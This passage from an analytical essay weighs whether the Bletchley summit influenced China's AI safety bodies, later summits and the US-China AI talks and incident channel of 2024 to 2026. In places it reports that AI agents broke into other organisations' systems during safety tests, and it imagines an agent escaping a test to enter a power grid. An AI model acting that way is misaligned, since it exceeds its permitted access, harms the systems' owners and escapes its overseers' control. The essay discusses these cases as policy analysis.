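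The most convincing explanation for CnAISDA is that China wanted to join the Network. DigiChina saw the new body as a sign that China still wanted to be included, and CnAISDA's English-only website and lack of testers fit this view. This motive explains the national framework less well, since the framework gives Chinese developers and users detailed guidance that a body meant only for diplomacy would hardly need.

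### Evidence that would isolate the summit's effect

The official introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) presents the framework as a way to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative rather than crediting Bletchley, and so does Xinhua's notice of the third version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Official credit would have been the simplest evidence that the summit influenced the framework, but its absence counts only slightly against that influence. A committee under a Chinese regulator would naturally credit Xi's initiative before a British one, wherever its ideas had come from.

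The content of the first framework is better evidence that the summit had an influence. Biotechnology was among the main concerns in the Declaration but absent from China's Initiative, and biological misuse then appeared in the Chinese framework less than a year later. This is what one would expect if Bletchley had influenced the drafters. But Chinese scientists could have read about the same danger in foreign research, and a CAICT report of June 2024 had cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, on the danger of an AI takeover. Early drafts or the drafters' recollections could show which source they used.

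The timing is only weak evidence of Bletchley's influence. Singer and colleagues found no immediate sign after the summit that China might set up its own institute. The first public enthusiasm for one came at a Beijing conference in June 2024, in reply to remarks by Max Tegmark, an American researcher. In April 2025, after CnAISDA's launch, a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. Singer and colleagues take this as a hint that CnAISDA's experts were influencing the leadership. The experts may have been, but Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had already warned against reckless competition in January, before the launch.

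Research output could provide a more systematic test of the summit's effect. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over the six months to May 2024. If the same method showed a sharp rise only after the summit, that would suggest the summit had an effect, though the release of better models at about the same time could also have caused the rise. The Carnegie study reports that research was already increasing by 2023.

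It is unclear whether any of this depended on China's invitation. Britain and the United States would presumably have founded their institutes anyway, and Chinese laboratories could have used published British software even if China had not attended the summit. The companies' commitments in particular suggest that the invitation may not have been necessary, since China's government agreed to none of the main texts in Seoul, but 17 Chinese companies accepted a close copy of one of them seven months later. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that ideas about safety can spread between political systems without formal international institutions.

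The best argument for the invitation is that excluding China could have made those ideas politically toxic there. Chinese officials might have found it harder to adopt the language of frontier safety if Britain had presented it as belonging to a club that shut China out. In September 2026 China Daily mocked a proposal from American AI leaders to moderate development as "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Yet Beijing published *Framework 3.0*, which warns about self-improving models, on the same day as the editorial. Testimony from officials who handled safety proposals before and after November 2023 would show whether the invitation made those proposals easier to accept. Without such testimony, the most plausible example of the summit's influence is CnAISDA, which copied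 a kind of institution that did not exist before Bletchley. But China might have built the same body even if Britain had never invited it, in order to gain admission to the club.

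## Later summits and direct talks with Beijing, 2024 to 2026

### The Paris statement of February 2025

China stayed in the series of summits that began at Bletchley, but their focus soon changed. After Seoul, France hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. President Emmanuel Macron's government called it the AI Action Summit and concentrated on innovation, practical uses, jobs and the environment. The first full edition of the scientific report had come out less than a fortnight earlier, but the programme included it under only one heading, trust in AI.

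Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, including China, India, Japan and four other G7 countries. The United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, which had invited China to Bletchley.

The British government explained briefly that the statement did not go far enough in defining global governance of AI or in addressing its effects on national security. The United States had the opposite concern, expressed most clearly in Vice-President JD Vance's Paris speech, in which he said that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain's explanation fits its decision that same month to replace "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. But it was also convenient for a government that wanted good relations with a new American president, and the Bletchley Declaration,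 which Britain had drafted, was hardly more precise about global governance.

Vance also warned other leaders against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI, a phrase most listeners took to mean China. China's signature may have made the statement less attractive to the US government, but it was probably not the main obstacle to US support. A year later, in Delhi, the United States endorsed a text that China also endorsed.

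China had little reason to refuse to sign the Paris statement, which imposed no duty on Chinese developers. It called for wider access to AI, a smaller digital divide and less market concentration, and Beijing had asked for much the same in its Global AI Governance Initiative. China's representative in Paris, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, was far more senior than the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley. He said that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the results.

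### What became of the language on frontier risk

The Paris statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It promised further work on AI's risks to reliable information but did not repeat the Declaration's references to catastrophic harm, loss of control or biotechnology. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and other AI safety specialists were also disappointed.

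India hosted the next summit in Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The summit's themes were people, planet and progress, and only one of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the final declaration. It treated security and trust mainly as conditions for spreading the benefits of AI, and relied on voluntary measures.

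| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing the text | 28, and the European Union | 58 | More than 80 |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Main subject | Risks of frontier AI | Access, jobs, sustainability | Sharing the benefits of AI |

China endorsed all three texts, so its presence cannot explain why the two later ones are weaker on frontier risk. China was also not noticeably less willing to discuss the subject in 2025. CnAISDA, which was presented at a side event in Paris, proposed warning thresholds for catastrophic and even existential risks, neither of which the governments' statement mentioned.

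The growing number of countries is a more plausible explanation, since each new signatory might have objected to something, but the lists of signatories give it only limited support. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 22 had agreed to the Declaration at Bletchley. Another 21 belonged to the European Union, which had agreed to it on their behalf, and New Zealand had joined in 2024. The remaining 14 were new, including Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Thailand and the Vatican. The other 44 had already accepted the word "catastrophic", directly or through the Union, and could presumably have accepted it again.

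The change of host and agenda explains more. Britain organised its summit to get a first international statement on the most extreme risks. France wanted investment, and Macron announced almost €110 billion of planned private spending on AI in the country and said that Europe was "too slow" for investors. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, which encouraged governments to promote their own AI companies. The Delhi summit ran alongside a trade exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors.

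Inviting more countries may still have affected the summit texts indirectly. A host that wants 100 delegations has to offer something to countries with no frontier developers, and most of those need computing power and trained people more urgently than protection from a model that does not exist yet. The guest list and the agenda changed together, so their effects are hard to separate completely. But the simple version of the critics' argument, that China's signature is what waters a text down, can be ruled out.

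### China's offer of its own organisation

Before Bletchley, Shen Yi had suggested that China hold its own global meeting on AI. Premier Li Qiang went further on 26 July 2025, when he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Three days earlier, President Donald Trump had published an American plan for winning the AI race, and Li warned against letting a few countries and companies keep the technology to themselves.

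The action plan has 13 points, most of them about development, such as digital infrastructure, data, open-source software, technical standards and help for poorer countries. The part on safety calls for timely assessment of risks, a system for testing and grading them, and the sharing of information about threats. The plan is closer to the Declaration's agenda than China's 2023 Initiative was, but like both texts, it sets no standard that developers must meet. It also supports the United Nations' scientific panel and its planned dialogue on AI governance.

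China suggested Shanghai as the organisation's headquarters. Chinese diplomats explained the idea at a meeting during the conference to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. Attending did not make these countries members or commit them to anything. Xi promoted the organisation again that November to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders meeting in South Korea.

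In principle, the organisation would be a universal forum. Its founder would also choose the agenda, write the first draft and provide the secretariat, as Britain did at Bletchley. That might appeal to governments worried about rules made in Washington, but it would be a problem for those worried about rules made in Beijing. The more important difficulty for frontier risk is that an organisation without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers, just as the 2023 testing agreement left out the Chinese ones.

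After talks with the United States in September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In the same answer, he said the United Nations should have the central role.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Xi and President Joe Biden met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second round.

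The two presidents made a more definite commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, agreeing that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that detects missiles may be wrong, and if it can also order a launch, nobody can catch the error in time. The United States had already published the same policy in 2022, so its promise changed nothing at home, but China had not said this publicly before. China's promise may have been equally easy to keep, since there is no sign that it had planned to give a machine this decision. Inspectors cannot examine a nuclear power's command system to verify compliance. The agreement may still have reassured each side a little about the other's intentions. It also dealt with a military use of AI, a subject the Declaration did not address.

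Little more followed for 18 months. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which carries an AFP report, attributes the lull to China's determination to narrow the American lead.

### The dialogue agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, they "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "protocol" that would, above all, keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. TAG24 reported that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". But Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, and neither government wanted criminals to have such a model.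 Two rivals need less trust in each other to work against a common enemy than to promise to limit themselves.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the new talks might cover more than the 2024 talks did, including AI's effect on jobs for young people. He thought discussing the export of advanced chips separately might improve the atmosphere.

The first round took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Deutsche Welle, says the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. American companies had been reporting that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests, and several of their leaders were calling for slower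 development of the most powerful models.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led this round, as CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported. They held it during the two countries' regular trade talks, in the same round that dealt with tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesman for China's commerce ministry on the subject. Trade officials have the authority to make a bargain, which scientists from a safety institute lack. But Sun had wanted to keep AI safety separate from the dispute over chips, and talks led by the same people as a tariff negotiation can easily stop when the negotiation does.

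The presidents agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence". Beijing treated the New York meeting as the first dialogue, while Washington described the November talks as the inaugural ones.

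### How an incident channel would work

If an AI agent belonging to an American company escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese power grid, engineers in China would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably suspect an attack by its government. Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion, identify the agent and help to shut it down. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called the channel a possible step in the right direction for such cases, but said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

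The channel's main weakness is that a message is useful only if the receiver believes it, and a real attacker would send the same message. The United States and China would therefore have to build trust partly through experience, by reporting small incidents truthfully before a large one occurs. Washington would also have to learn of an incident before it could report it, and a company may not notice for days what its agents have done.

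The agreement left most of the practical details open. Stephen Wu, an investment manager, asked in the same article whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion or a financial market crash could all count as incidents.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested an agenda for the November talks between China and the United States. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the two sides had left specific problems for November because time had been very short in September. The commentary proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour mean that a model is seriously out of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to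 report. It also called for more countries to have a voice.

The suggestion about failures to report would make the channel more substantive, because it would penalize governments that stay silent. It is also the least likely to succeed, since a government would have to admit that it knew about a dangerous failure in one of its own companies' products or accept a penalty for concealing it from a rival.

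### Shenzhen and the round due in November

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against "illusions" about their differences.

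The 2023 agreement on testing models before release did not include China. Three years later, the American government was offering to discuss such testing with Beijing directly. The offer was narrower than the agreement, since exchanging good practice does not require anyone to share test results for a particular model.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside that year's APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI and drug control, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, including computing power. The same newspaper noted that the treasury had helped to draft the new measures. Bessent, who led the department, was also running the safety dialogue that month.

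The most striking claim from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would extend the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to warfare in general.

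In China's more cautious account, the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but it specifies no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. The article also raised the question of what would count as human involvement. If a commander had to approve only the operation as a whole, rather than every strike, an army could leave thousands of individual decisions to software. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Until they publish a common text, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation than as an agreement.

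The Shenzhen meeting did not replace the round of official talks due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that both sides had set the talks for 27 November and were preparing for them through the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described them as due. There is no public confirmation that the talks took place on the 27th, and no published result.

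In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before releasing a system. An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. A common minimum for safety work before release could prevent some incidents, but it would require both governments to impose duties on their companies, and Trump had ruled out anything like this. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

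### Starmer in Beijing and the idea of Xi at the G7

Britain created no comparable channel. Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, visited Beijing and Shanghai from 28 to 31 January 2026, the first British prime minister to visit China in eight years. He and Xi agreed on a "long-term, consistent comprehensive strategic partnership". The main results were a lower Chinese tariff on Scotch whisky, visa-free travel for British citizens, a study of a possible agreement on trade in services, and cooperation against the smuggling of migrants in small boats, but they did not include an agreement on AI.

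AI may have come up in private, and the partnership allows for later talks on it. Even so, the visit suggests that Britain, which had argued hardest for engaging China on frontier risk, no longer made this a priority in its dealings with Beijing. Trust between the two countries was still low, and the British delegation used disposable phones during the trip for fear of eavesdropping.

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and Macron was reportedly considering inviting Xi to the leaders' summit at Évian in June. Japan objected, as it reportedly had to China's invitation to Bletchley.

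Japan's case was stronger this time. In 2023 Britain could partly meet Japan's wish for the G7 to agree first, because Bletchley was a separate event. Inviting Xi to the G7 itself would have put him in the meeting where the allies work out their common positions. Japan was also in a serious diplomatic crisis with China by then, so its objection was about much more than AI. Overruling Japan would have lost some trust among allies, and the French idea offered no particular agreement on frontier AI in return.

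Xi appears not to have gone to Évian in June. The Straits Times counted Shenzhen as his third meeting of the year with Trump, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, so its count includes no meeting at Évian. This evidence is indirect, and it leaves unclear whether Macron ever sent an invitation, whether Japan's objection stopped him or whether Xi declined. Guests often attend part of a G7 summit, so France could have copied Britain's two-part format, but such an invitation would probably have drawn the complaint that Chinese commentators made in 2023 about waiting outside while others decided.

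### Whether these channels came from Bletchley

The order of events is the best evidence for the view that the direct talks built on Bletchley. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI two weeks after their governments endorsed the Declaration, which showed that both countries could accept the same description of the danger. That must have made the subject less risky for the officials preparing the meeting. But they had probably begun work on it earlier, because two weeks is very little time to develop a new agenda item for a presidential summit.

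The later talks also resembled the 2023 agenda. Bessent's list of topics in the autumn of 2026 included AI agents that nobody can control, the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, and testing before release, all of which had come up at Bletchley. The summit may not explain the resemblance, because the dangers had become much easier to see for unrelated reasons. After the break-ins of the summer of 2026, an official who had never heard of the Declaration could have written the same list.

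The evidence on the other side is more specific. Washington proposed the incident channel while American companies were reporting break-ins by their own AI agents. Rivals have set up such channels after a scare before. The United States and the Soviet Union established their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, without a multilateral summit to prepare it. The Trump administration was also unlikely to be following Bletchley's example. It had refused to sign the Paris statement and had taken its name off the scientific report, and Trump was attacking "globalist" regulation on the same trip on which he discussed AI with Xi. Kyle Chan explained Trump's interest in the talks differently, saying that Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident that America was ahead.

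The people and institutions involved also suggest that the Bletchley summit had little influence on the dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng ran it through the trade talks, and no safety institute had a visible part in it. TAG24 and Centrum.cz both cited the nuclear agreement of 2024 as a precedent and did not mention the summit. This omission is only slight evidence, because journalists naturally compare one presidential meeting with another.

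Bletchley probably made the Geneva talks of 2024 somewhat easier to arrange, but those talks led to little. Bletchley's connection to the dialogue of 2026 is weaker still, because the incidents of 2026 would have given Washington and Beijing the same reason to talk if Britain had held the summit without China or not held it at all. The most useful missing evidence is the minutes of the preparations for the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2023, which would show whether AI was on the agenda before China accepted Britain's invitation.
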